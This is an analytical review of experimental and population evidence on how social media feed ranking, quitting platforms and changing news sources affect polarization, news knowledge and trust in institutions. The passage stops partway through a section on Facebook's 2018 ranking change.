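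*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (William Brady and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Bluesky. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, participants used one of three custom feeds as their default. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them chronologically. The third, called "diversified extremity", also used predicted engagement but ranked toxic posts lower and constructive ones higher. The original plan reserved at least a quarter of this feed's partisan content for posts from the other side. The feed also penalized accounts that posted more than five times in 24 hours, which only about the most active 1% do.

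Northwestern University (2026) reports that engagement-based ranking amplified toxic political posts and posts that combined group identity, moral language and emotion. The redesigned feed reduced this amplification without making people's overall experience worse. This supports the audits of X, and unlike the auditors, these researchers knew every detail of the ranking formulas. But they wrote the engagement formula themselves and removed hate speech and spam before ranking the posts, so a company's feed might contain more hostile content than theirs did. The redesigned feed also changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which changes mattered.

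In weekly surveys, participants estimated how much of Bluesky's content was toxic and how acceptable other users found such posts. They also rated how each party felt about the other. It is hard to show that such answers are wrong. A reviewer of Brady's original plan gave the example of a feed that raises people's estimate of how acceptable others find divisive posts from 60 to 70 out of 100. If the true figure is 85, the feed has made their belief more accurate.

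In the final survey, participants also report how acceptable they find toxic posts, which partly addresses this problem. Their average answer can serve as the true figure for the group, although the group may not resemble Bluesky as a whole. The true figure can also change. If a feed full of insults makes people more tolerant of insults, they may be right to believe that others have become more tolerant too. The feed would then have changed the norm itself, which could be worse than making people misjudge it.

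Another reviewer objected to the sample size. With the 1,600 participants originally planned, the experiment could reliably detect only effects on attitudes of about 0.10 SD or more, which is several times the effect that Stray and colleagues found on polarization. An experiment of that size works well for measuring what a feed shows people, but it could easily miss a small change in their own hostility or behavior.

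### Slanted videos

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tested the effects of one-sidedness rather than hostility. Naijia Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total, using YouTube videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In the first three, participants started with an assigned video and then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. Three of the four recommendations on slanted lists took the same side as the previous video, compared with two on balanced lists. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average.

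The slanted lists changed which videos people chose but hardly changed their attitudes. Compared with balanced lists, they raised the share of liberal videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. In one of the two minimum wage experiments, slanted lists moved conservatives 0.03 and some moderates 0.05 toward the conservative position on a scale from 0 to 1. They had no other significant effects on policy views and no consistent effect on affective polarization or trust in the media.

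The treatment was weaker than the term "filter bubble" suggests, since a difference of 12 percentage points over four choices amounts to about half a video per person. But the experiments were sensitive enough to detect some persuasion. Among moderates who received slanted lists, those who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative views than those who started with a liberal one.

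The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory of steadily more extreme recommendations. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect on their views than sequences that stayed at the same level. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that months of exposure might have an effect and that a small group might be especially vulnerable.

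### Comparing the experiments

The four studies changed different content for very different lengths of time.

| Study | Content changed | Duration | What moved | What did not measurably move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts on X | 7 days | Warmth toward the other party; anger and sadness while using X | Engagement; emotions reported afterward |
| Stray and colleagues | Five mixes of constructive, hostile, surprising and news posts | About 3 to 4 months | Polarization index and social trust, for the better; user experience, for the worse | News knowledge; empathy; support for violence |
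| Brady and colleagues | The whole ranking formula on Bluesky | 8 weeks | Amount of toxic and divisive political content | Overall experience of the platform |
| Liu and colleagues | Political balance of recommended videos | About 23 minutes | Which videos people chose | Most policy views; affective polarization |

This pattern may arise because hostile content affects feelings toward the other party more than one-sided content does. A video arguing calmly against a higher minimum wage gives viewers little reason to despise anyone. This would also explain why removing hostile posts from X had an effect while demoting like-minded sources on Facebook did not. But it doesn't explain why Add News reduced polarization without removing any posts. The extra news may have pushed some hostile posts further down, where fewer people saw them, or articles from varied outlets may have made the other side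 seem more reasonable.

Duration is less useful as an explanation, because the clearest effect on feelings came after only a week and the much longer experiment by Stray and colleagues found a smaller one. But the two experiments also differed in whom they included. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only X users whose feeds were at least 5% political, while the extension used by Stray and colleagues changed feeds on all three platforms for many people who saw little politics and so had few hostile posts in their feeds to begin with.

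### Turning points into years

Both X studies compare their effects with the long rise of polarization in the United States. Stray and colleagues say the gap between the parties on the feeling thermometer has grown by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so their effect of 1.5 points equals 2.5 years of growth at that rate. Piccardi and colleagues equate their changes of 2.11 and 2.48 points with 3 and 3.6 years, which implies a rate of about 0.7 points a year.

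These figures in years are less precise than they sound. The confidence interval for the 1.5-point effect corresponds to a range from no change to about five years. The two studies' figures are also not directly comparable, because Piccardi and colleagues report only warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 points are a change in the gap between the two parties.

Converting points to years also makes small effects seem large because polarization grows slowly. A reduction of 1.5 points is less than 4% of the 40-point gap among participants. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* mentions that one-time interventions, such as a conversation or a quiz, reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 points before the effect wears off. By the same arithmetic, a single conversation could temporarily undo nine years of polarization.

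Prosocial Ranking Challenge reasonably argues that a new ranking rule has the advantage of lasting, since a platform can leave it in place indefinitely. But the rule's effect may not grow over time. If a new rule lowered the gap once by 1.5 points and the causes of the long-term rise continued, the gap would return to its old level after two and a half years, though it would remain 1.5 points lower than it would have been without the rule. The conversion also assumes that the effect applies to the whole country, but people who don't use these platforms would benefit only indirectly, if at all.

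The comparison also doesn't show how much of the rise ranking caused, because a treatment can relieve a problem that something else caused. To estimate ranking's share, researchers would need to know how much extra hostile content people saw each year because of ranking, and how much of its effect on their feelings lasted.

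## Experiments on quitting platforms and changing news sources

Experiments that pay people to quit a platform measure the effect of the whole platform, so they provide evidence about ranking only under certain conditions.

### When quitting limits the effect of ranking

As a simple model, a platform's effect on an attitude has two parts:

total effect = effect of ranking + effect of everything else

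The effect of everything else is the difference between a platform with a chronological feed and no platform at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that quitting a platform lowers polarization by 0.03 standard deviations (SD), so using it raises polarization by 0.03 SD. If everything else on the platform also raises polarization or has no effect, ranking adds at most 0.03 SD. But if contact with a wide range of acquaintances lowers polarization by 0.05 SD, ranking must add 0.08 SD to produce the same total. A small total effect is therefore an upper limit on ranking's effect only if the rest of the platform does not lower polarization. Nor would a large total show that ranking was responsible, because a chronological feed might have done the same harm.

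Quitting a platform also differs from abolishing it. People who quit spend some of their free time on other ranked feeds, while their friends stay on the platform and politicians keep writing for its audience. A few weeks away also may not undo opinions that formed over ten years.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram before US elections

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to give up Facebook for four weeks around the 2018 midterm elections. From the 61% who would accept less than $102, they randomly chose some to quit for that sum. More than 90% of those chosen complied.

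Quitting freed an average of an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They did not turn to other news sources, and they reported spending 15% less time on news overall. Their scores on an index of news knowledge fell by 0.19 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. An index of political polarization fell by 0.16 SD. The parties' supporters moved 0.10 SD closer on policy issues, but the change in affective polarization was smaller (0.06 SD) and not statistically significant.

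The Meta election project repeated the test on a much larger scale in 2020. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of these users $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election and the rest $25 to stay away for one week, so the comparison covers the remaining five weeks. Because some people logged in anyway, the researchers adjusted the results to estimate the effect of quitting completely.

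Leaving Facebook lowered affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 SD, and leaving Instagram lowered it by 0.030 SD. Neither result was statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Views on policy issues did not move closer together, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than 0.04 SD. This conflicts with the 2018 result. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people get political information from many sources during a presidential election, so losing one matters less. The two experiments also asked about different issues.

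The clearest change was in political participation, which fell by 0.167 standard deviations among people who left Facebook. Most of the drop was in online activities, such as posting about politics and signing petitions, and these people were about as likely to vote as before.

The chronological feed experiment took place on the same platforms during the same election, so it helps interpret the results of the quitting experiment. If Facebook's ranking had been raising polarization a lot while the rest of the platform lowered it, quitting might have had no measurable effect, but switching to a chronological feed should have reduced polarization. The switch made no significant difference. It is therefore unlikely that Facebook's ranking had a large effect on polarization that a few weeks or months without it would reverse.

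The quitting experiments also test the idea that turning off ranking on X changed nothing because people still saw the activists they had started to follow. People who left Facebook no longer saw posts there from accounts they followed, but their feelings about the other party barely changed. If Facebook had made them more hostile in earlier years, that hostility must have lasted without regular exposure to the platform.

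People who left Facebook still used other ranked feeds. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left spent about 8 more minutes a day on apps such as YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat, and 2 more on Instagram. The comparison group spent 43 minutes a day on Facebook, so other social media replaced nearly a quarter of that time.

### Results from other countries

In Bosnia and Herzegovina, quitting Facebook worsened people's attitudes toward other ethnic groups. Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, asked a random half of their participants to leave Facebook for a week in July 2019. The week included the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, when Bosnians discuss the war of the 1990s most intensely. Regard for the country's other ethnic groups was 0.24 SD lower among people who left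 than among people who stayed, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Those who left also seemed less willing to cooperate with other groups, by 0.21 SD, but that difference could more easily be due to chance.

People who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family, which may be one reason for the harm. In a town where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, that probably meant hearing only one side's memories of the war. When Asimovic and colleagues divided participants by where they lived, the harm appeared only in the less ethnically mixed towns. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation.

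If they are right, Facebook as a whole was reducing hostility by giving people contact they lacked offline. In that case, the study can't rule out large harm from ranking, because the benefits of contact could have hidden it. The study was also small, and many participants dropped out. Of the 263 participants the researchers contacted and asked to leave Facebook, 60% finished, compared with 75% of the 258 asked to stay. Those who dropped out may have differed from those who finished in ways nobody measured.

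*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 2,246 people in France during the 2022 presidential election. Those asked to quit Facebook knew less about the news but were no more or less polarized overall. Fewer than four in ten of them reported staying off it completely, so the experiment may understate the effects of quitting.

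About half of the people asked to quit also received messages advising them, among other things, to check information against other sources and to look for news elsewhere. Arceneaux and colleagues found little evidence that the messages made recipients better informed. Zengin's *Stop Blaming Social Media for Everything* reports a stronger version of the test, run with 4,971 people before the 2024 US election. Half were offered an incentive to leave Facebook for two weeks. A separately chosen half were encouraged to install an app that offered politically balanced news and daily reminders to read it. Neither measure had much effect.

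These studies come from few countries, and the Bosnian result suggests that the setting matters. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to run the same experiment in 23 countries, collecting data throughout 2026. More than 8,000 people are to reduce their social media use for two weeks. The researchers will measure news knowledge, exposure to hostility, attitudes toward other groups and well-being, and check whether the effects depend on a country's income, inequality or level of democracy. *Nature* provisionally accepted the paper before the main data collection, so the results should be published even if they are disappointing.

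### Less informed and less misinformed

The most consistent finding is that people who leave Facebook know less about current events. But Facebook also spreads falsehoods, so leaving could protect people from believing them. The 2020 experiment is the best test of this because it measured knowledge of the news and belief in falsehoods separately. It also measured two kinds of trust.

| Kind of outcome | What participants judged | Effect of leaving Facebook |
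|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge of the news | Whether recent events had really happened | Scores fell by 0.098 SD |
| Belief in false claims | Which widely shared claims were true and which were false | Scores rose by 0.042 SD, not significant after correction |
| Trust in a source | Whether political information on Facebook is trustworthy | Trust fell by 0.040 SD |
| Trust in elections | Statements such as "elections are conducted without fraud" | No significant change; effects above 0.04 SD ruled out |

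People who left were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They were also less likely to believe that the election had involved millions of fraudulent ballots. Their belief in true claims on the misinformation quiz did not change, so they improved by rejecting more false ones.

Both effects are small compared with the gap between participants with and without a college degree. The loss of news knowledge was about 18% of that gap, and the gain on false claims was about 7%. The gain is also less certain than the loss. Its P value was 0.012, but after the correction the researchers would expect about 13% of findings this strong to be false alarms, above their limit of 5%. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the researchers, was surprised that they could detect any effect on false beliefs,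 because most users see little misinformation, according to PsyPost's *Did access to Facebook help Trump in the 2020 election*.

Subtracting one score from the other would not show whether people were better off. Someone who misses the news of an outbreak can hear about it from a neighbor the next day, while someone who believes in a false cure may refuse the real one even after hearing about it. But neighbors may never pass on an obscure early warning, and in that case ignorance is more dangerous than false belief.

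In Bosnia, people who left Facebook scored 0.27 SD lower on a news quiz that subtracted wrong answers from right ones, but part of that gap reflects uncertainty rather than mistakes. They answered "unsure" to an average of 3.62 of the eight questions, compared with 3.29 among people who stayed. People who are unsure accept a correction more readily than people who firmly hold a false belief.

The results on trust are mostly reassuring. Leaving Facebook made people trust political information there slightly less, without changing their trust in other news sources. Among the heaviest users, however, Allcott and colleagues found that access to Facebook lowered confidence in the election. Everyone could return to the platform on November 4, so the experiment did not test how the false claims of fraud that spread after election day affected people who would otherwise have missed them.

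### WhatsApp, where nobody ranks the messages

Experiments on WhatsApp suggest that this mixture of news and falsehood also arises without ranking. The app doesn't rank messages, and its users receive much of their political material through groups.

Before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues gave people an incentive to avoid images, videos and audio on WhatsApp for three weeks. They report in *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* (2023) that participants saw fewer false rumors, but neither the accuracy of their beliefs nor their polarization changed significantly.

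The team then ran a larger study before elections in India, South Africa and Brazil in 2024. In *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues (2025) asked some people to avoid multimedia for four weeks and others to use WhatsApp for no more than 10 minutes a day. A comparison group changed its behavior for only three days. Of the 2,426 people who enrolled, 2,220 finished.

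Participants then looked at eight headlines, four true and four false, and reported which they had seen and which they believed. People who had cut back recognized fewer headlines of both kinds, but they were no better or worse at telling true from false. They also saw fewer uncivil political discussions. Cutting back did not change their views on policy or their feelings about other parties, ethnic groups or religions.

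News and rumors therefore arrive together even when no algorithm ranks them. An algorithm can still change the proportions. In 2020, Facebook's ranked feed contained a smaller share of posts from untrustworthy sources than its chronological feed. Removing reshared posts from Facebook while leaving the ranking in place also reduced people's knowledge of the news.

The WhatsApp study found no change in accuracy, but with about 2,200 participants it could easily miss an effect of 0.04 SD, so its result is compatible with the small improvement among people who left Facebook. Platforms without ranking can still do harm. VoxDev describes an experiment in India in which WhatsApp groups could improve voters' knowledge but might also increase polarization.

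### Adding news from the other side

In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) changed the news that people received on a platform instead of removing the platform. In early 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users answered a survey. At the end, a random third were offered subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, another third were offered up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News, and the rest were offered none. Subscribing took one click, and people weren't paid to do it. About half of those with an offer subscribed to at least one outlet. Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw.

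Many people read the news they were offered. Among those offered outlets from the other side, visits to those outlets' websites rose by 79% over two weeks, from an average of 1.7 to about 3. This counts against the strongest version of the demand theory, in which people ignore news they did not seek out.

About two months later, 17,635 people answered another survey. Those who had been offered outlets from the other side scored 0.03 SD lower on affective polarization than those offered outlets from their own. For people who subscribed because of the offer, the difference was 0.06 SD, or about 1 point on the feeling thermometer. Political opinions did not change, and Levy found no strong effects on knowledge. People may have understood the other party's reasons better without being persuaded by them.

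These effects are too small for the Meta experiment that demoted like-minded sources to have ruled them out. They are also close to what Stray and colleagues found for the "Add News" ranker.

Facebook delivered the two kinds of news unequally. In the two weeks after the offer, people with outlets from their own side saw 64 extra posts from them, while people with outlets from the other side saw only 31. Levy divided the gap using this formula:

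posts seen = subscriptions × each outlet's share of the feed × total posts viewed

For example, someone with two new subscriptions, each supplying 1% of the 2,000 posts in their feed, sees 40 posts from those outlets. If the algorithm halves each outlet's share, they see 20. All three factors were lower for news from the other side, but the outlets' share of the feed, which Levy attributes to the algorithm, explained the largest part of the gap. People offered these outlets also subscribed to fewer of them and seemed to use Facebook less afterward, which would give a company that wants engagement a reason to filter such news.

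Facebook's ranking could have produced this gap without comparing people's politics with those of the outlets. It used signals such as past clicks, and the gap grew slightly over time, as it would if the algorithm were learning from what people skipped. Levy did not compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, so the gap does not measure amplification. Among people who received no offer, the news in the feed was no more one-sided than the outlets they had chosen to follow. People who subscribe to an opposing outlet unprompted are probably unusually interested in it, so the algorithm is less likely to hide its posts.

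Levy also roughly estimated how a different feed would affect the gap in warmth between the parties. An equal mix of news from both sides would narrow it by about 3.9 points, but few people read such a balanced mix anywhere. If the news users saw through Facebook had the same mix as the news they reached by other routes, the gap would narrow by 0.24 to 0.62 points. Even that estimate includes the effects of users' own subscriptions and their friends' posts, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking.

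## Population studies of polarization and trust in institutions

Population studies can detect slow and indirect effects that short experiments miss, but they usually measure social media use or the arrival of the internet, not feed ranking.

### Mobile internet and confidence in government

Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first to let people browse the web freely and watch videos on a phone. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. Coverage reached regions in different years, so they could compare how attitudes changed in regions that gained it early and in those that gained it late.

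In the average region, another 39% of the population gained access during the decade. Guriev and colleagues estimate that this lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share of people who thought government corruption was widespread by 1.4 points, from 77%. Confidence fell by 3.5 points among rural residents. The effect on a combined measure of approval was as large as that of a 2.2-point rise in unemployment.

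Several checks suggest that mobile internet caused the decline in approval. Approval did not start falling before coverage arrived. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but very little of the web, did not have the same effect. 3G also did not change confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without going online.

Guriev and colleagues also compared places with more and less lightning, which damages network equipment and so slows the spread of coverage, mainly in poorer countries. Where lightning was rare, coverage grew faster for reasons unrelated to politics, and approval of the government fell. The estimated effect was about 2.5 times as large as in the simpler comparison for the same poorer countries, possibly because the lightning estimate mostly reflects places where people had known little about their government.

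Where governments heavily censored the internet, 3G still brought more people online but did not lower approval of the government, so what people saw online seems to have mattered more than access itself. Where the internet was uncensored, 3G lowered approval more in countries whose governments controlled newspapers and television, which left people few other sources of independent news.

### Warranted and unwarranted distrust

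Researchers can test whether distrust of an institution is warranted by checking whether it follows real misconduct. If mobile internet informed people, their opinion of their government would worsen mainly where the government had behaved badly, whereas if it only made them cynical, they would think worse of honest and dishonest governments alike.

The results mostly fit the second pattern. Guriev and colleagues measured actual corruption with an index that economists had built from analysts' reports for investors, not from public opinion. When the index rose by one standard deviation, the share of people who thought their government was clean fell by 2.9 percentage points in regions with full 3G coverage. In regions without coverage, it fell by only 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

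The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies, provided another test. Outside low-income countries, the more companies the leak named in a country, the more perceptions of corruption worsened in regions with 3G compared with regions without it. In the eight least corrupt countries, including Denmark, Japan and the United Kingdom, approval of the government rose as 3G spread.

Lower trust can be a more accurate judgment. Someone who stops trusting a corrupt government after watching a well-sourced video about its bribes understands the country better. A platform that hid the video would keep trust higher but leave the public worse informed.

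Some of the loss of trust may still have been unwarranted. If people's earlier opinions had been right on average, pleasant and unpleasant surprises should have roughly balanced, yet approval fell overall. One explanation is that friendly newspapers and broadcasters had made people too trusting, which would fit the larger effect in countries with a controlled press. Another is that political posts are mostly negative and readers do not allow for this. Guriev and colleagues had no data to test whether false stories contributed.

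Election results in 33 European democracies also suggest that coverage did more than expose corruption. The decade's growth in coverage cut the ruling party's vote share by 4.7 points and raised the share of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and of left-wing populists by 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Voters who had only learned about a government's misconduct could have switched to any of its rivals. Feeds that favor angry posts might have helped the populists, but so might their skill at campaigning online.

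Distrust can do harm even when it is warranted. In an epidemic, people who rightly believe that a minister takes bribes may ignore the minister's sound advice about infection.

### A review of 496 articles

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles published up to September 2021. The articles reported 354 associations between digital media use and the ten most-studied political outcomes. Only 24 articles provided causal evidence, from experiments or from statistical methods meant to rule out other explanations.

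| Outcome | All associations, mostly correlational | Causal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in institutions | Overwhelmingly lower with more use | Mostly lower |
| Polarization | Mostly higher | Mostly higher, with some exceptions |
| Support for populists | Mostly higher | Mostly higher |
| Political knowledge | Mixed, but more often higher | Mostly higher |
| Political participation | Mostly higher | Mostly higher |

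The agreement between the two columns is some evidence that the correlations do not come only from differences between heavy users of digital media and other people. But Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues counted the directions of effects, not their sizes, so a small loss of trust counts as much as a large one. Unpublished null results could also make the pattern look more consistent than it is. Researchers had preregistered only 13 of the 354 measurements, and the team asked for unpublished work but received nothing it could use.

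Most of the beneficial effects appeared in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, while the harmful ones appeared mainly in Europe and the United States. This contrast partly reflects what researchers chose to study. The causal articles on participation, for example, mostly covered voting in established democracies and protest elsewhere.

The result also depends on how the team judged a loss of trust. They counted it as harmful in established democracies but left the interpretation to the reader under authoritarian governments, because losing faith in one may be a step toward democracy. Losing trust in a democratic government that has just been caught in a scandal may not be harmful either, but the team's method would still count it as harm.

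Stephan Lewandowsky, one of the team, went further in University of Bristol's *New international study concludes digital media can fuel polarisation and populism*, saying that in mature democracies social media use "causes increased polarisation and decreased trust in institutions". The causal evidence on trust is too thin and varied to support such a general statement. For instance, one of the US experiments changed people's browser settings to favor partisan news sites and found a lasting loss of trust in mainstream media. This finding concerns news sources, not social media feeds. The review also ended before the publication of Meta's 2020 election experiments, which detected no effect on polarization or trust.

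### Polarization among people who were rarely online

In the United States, polarization grew most among people least likely to use the internet. *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) combined nine measures into an index, including feelings toward the parties and how often people voted for the same party in different races. Between 1996 and 2012, the index rose by 0.38 points among people aged 75 and over but by only 0.05 among those aged 18 to 39. In 2012, fewer than 20% of the older group used social media, compared with 80% of the younger group.

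By a rough calculation, people's own use of social media could explain little of the rise. If social media caused the entire increase among the younger adults, the effect per user would be about 0.06 points (0.05 ÷ 0.80). If older users reacted the same way, their own use would have added at most about 0.01 points to the oldest group's average, or 3% of that group's increase.

Boxell's VoxEU summary of a later version extends the comparison to 2016, with similar results. It also reports a steady rise in polarization since 1972, with no change of pace when the internet arrived.

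Critics can reply that older users might react more strongly to what they see, or that something else might have made younger adults less polarized, hiding the harm from social media. The effects could also spread to people who don't use social media, for example when they see a politician on television who became famous through hostile posts. Boxell and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, but answered in a research brief for the Cato Institute that such spillovers would have to be quite large relative to the direct effect for the internet to be the main cause.

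According to VoxEU, a 2017 study by Yphtach Lelkes, Gaurav Sood and Shanto Iyengar also found that broadband had a modest direct effect on affective polarization. The researchers used differences in state laws that made broadband networks easier or harder to build. They doubted that broadband was the main cause of rising polarization, since the rise had begun at least two decades before most people were online.

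The comparison by age provides the least evidence about the effects of ranking. Its data end in 2016, the year Twitter and Instagram introduced ranked feeds, so they don't cover what happened after people had used those feeds for several years.

### Trends in twelve countries

If the internet were the main cause of polarization, polarization should have risen wherever internet use spread. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) tested this prediction with 149 surveys from twelve wealthy countries. In the United States, affective polarization grew from 27.4 points on the feeling thermometer in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. Over roughly the same period, it shrank in six of the other countries.

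In a 2020 draft covering nine countries, Boxell and colleagues concluded that changes distinctive to the United States, such as growing racial divisions and partisan cable news, explained the pattern better than changes common to all countries. They left that conclusion out of the published abstract. Their estimates for the years before and after 2000 are a good reason for caution.

| Country | Whole period (points per decade) | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
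|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

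In every country except Switzerland, polarization rose faster after 2000 than before, or fell more slowly. A cause that reached all these countries at about the same time, such as the internet, could produce that pattern. The American figures also show an acceleration that does not appear in VoxEU's broader index, which combines feelings about the parties with voting habits and policy views.

The evidence for a shift shared across countries is still weak. Apart from Germany, each country had only three to seven surveys after 2000, and the United States is the only one whose later rise clearly differs from zero. Facebook and Twitter did not exist in 2000, and with so few surveys it is impossible to tell whether a change began in 2001 or 2012.

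Boxell and colleagues also compared each country's trend in polarization with trends in possible causes. Polarization did not grow faster where internet use or online news grew faster. It grew fastest where politicians of different parties had moved furthest apart and where the nonwhite share of the population had risen most. But twelve countries are too few for firm conclusions, and politicians may have moved apart because their voters did. If hostile posts also reward politicians for taking extreme positions, some of the polarization that seems to come from politicians could have originated online.

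### Trust in government, news and science today

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed people in 33 of its member countries in 2025. According to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 43% had little or none. In the countries with data for all three survey years, the share with high or moderately high trust fell from 43.2% in 2021 to 40.8% in 2023, then rose to 42.7% in 2025.

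The United States did not take part, but a separate American survey asked the same question in spring 2026, and 27% of respondents said they trusted the federal government (Partnership for Public Service, *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*).

Trust in news has fallen further. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* puts it at 37% across 48 markets, citing the latest Digital News Report, an annual survey of almost 100,000 people. Trust fell in 29 of those markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru.

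Trust in government did not keep falling on average in the OECD countries. It should have if ranked feeds were steadily reducing trust in every institution. People also still trust the police, courts and armed forces more than national governments. However, other influences could have hidden some damage. Trust in many governments rose early in the pandemic and then fell back, so comparisons that start in 2021 may mislead.

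The evidence on trust in science does not fit a general loss of trust either. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues cite a multinational survey in which digital media use was associated with greater trust in science, although pandemic studies linked it to lower trust in vaccines.

In the surveys, people who think their government bases decisions on the best available evidence and responds to the public also tend to trust it more. So do people who feel they have a say in what it does, but OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) finds that only 31% feel this way. Distrust among people who feel they have no say is warranted if the government does ignore them, but not if a misleading post gave them that impression. Their survey answers would be the same in both cases.

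Comparing people who use the internet with people who don't has similar problems. *The impact of internet use in the digital era*, a study of Chinese survey data from 2021, found that people who did not use the internet had more political trust. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G had no effect where governments censored the internet, so the gap in China may partly reflect who goes online.

### Why these studies cannot isolate ranking

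When 3G reached a region, people gained search engines, news sites, WhatsApp and ranked feeds at about the same time, so the fall in approval that Guriev and colleagues measured combines the effects of all of them. They found that the effect of 3G stayed about the same from 2008 to 2017. Twitter and Instagram had chronological feeds for most of those years, so the effect did not require ranking on those two platforms. But Facebook ranked posts for much of the period and could have contributed.

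Many newspapers also cut staff or closed as advertising moved online. Because of this, people might know less about their local government, or distrust the remaining news outlets, even if every platform had kept a chronological feed. Comparing regions with and without mobile internet does not control for this, because the internet helped cause the newspapers' decline.

Politics is even harder to separate from ranking, since each can affect the other. Suppose a party chooses a more aggressive leader, whose posts draw many replies, and the algorithm then shows those posts to more people. If polarization rises, national surveys cannot show how much it would have risen with the same leader and chronological feeds. Statistically adjusting for the leader's behavior would not solve this problem. If the party chose that leader because hostile posts do well in ranked feeds, the adjustment would remove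 part of the effect researchers wanted to measure.

A population study of ranking would need places where people had similar internet access, news and politics but different feeds. When a platform changes its ranking in every country at once, no such comparison group remains. Experiments can create one, but only among the people who take part. In one experiment, Stray and colleagues changed the ranking rule, and trust in other people rose slightly.

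## What happens when ranking changes for everyone

Experiments change the feeds of only a few thousand people. Politicians, publishers and ordinary users have no reason to post anything different, because nearly all of their readers still have the old feed. If ranking influences what people post, both groups in the experiment see posts shaped by the old ranking, so comparing the groups won't reveal that influence.

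Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the posts available to a user are hostile and that ranking raises their share of the feed to 14%. An experiment that switches some people to a chronological feed will find a difference of 4 percentage points. But suppose also that posters have grown more hostile over the years because ranking rewarded hostility, and that only 7% of available posts would be hostile if everyone had always had a chronological feed. The full effect of ranking is then 7 points, of which the experiment detects 4. If ranking had instead encouraged calmer posts, the experiment would overstate the harm.

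### The argument about supply

In a November commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking rewards some messages, the people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of information available to everyone gradually changes. Clementson therefore sees no contradiction between mixed findings on short-term persuasion and serious long-term risks. The Meta experiments and the X experiment tested whether a feed changes the person reading it, not whether ranking changes the supply of information.

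The supply of posts can also change without anyone learning to post differently. If a hundred commentators never alter their style but the angriest ten gain followers twice as fast as the rest, the average post that people see becomes angrier. A study that tracks the same accounts over time would miss this, because each account's style stays the same.

The argument is hard to test with experiments on readers, because almost any result would be compatible with it, but it can be tested on posters. It would be seriously weakened if a major change in ranking didn't change what they posted, or if their posts had turned hostile before the ranking changed. It would also be weaker if posts became just as hostile on platforms with chronological feeds, where likes from followers reward posters without algorithmic ranking.

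### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook began to favor posts that it expected to produce "meaningful social interactions". Using internal documents, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021) that the new formula counted a like as 1 point, a reaction emoji as 5 and a substantial comment as 30. A post likely to start an argument with ten long comments could therefore score as highly as one likely to draw 300 likes.

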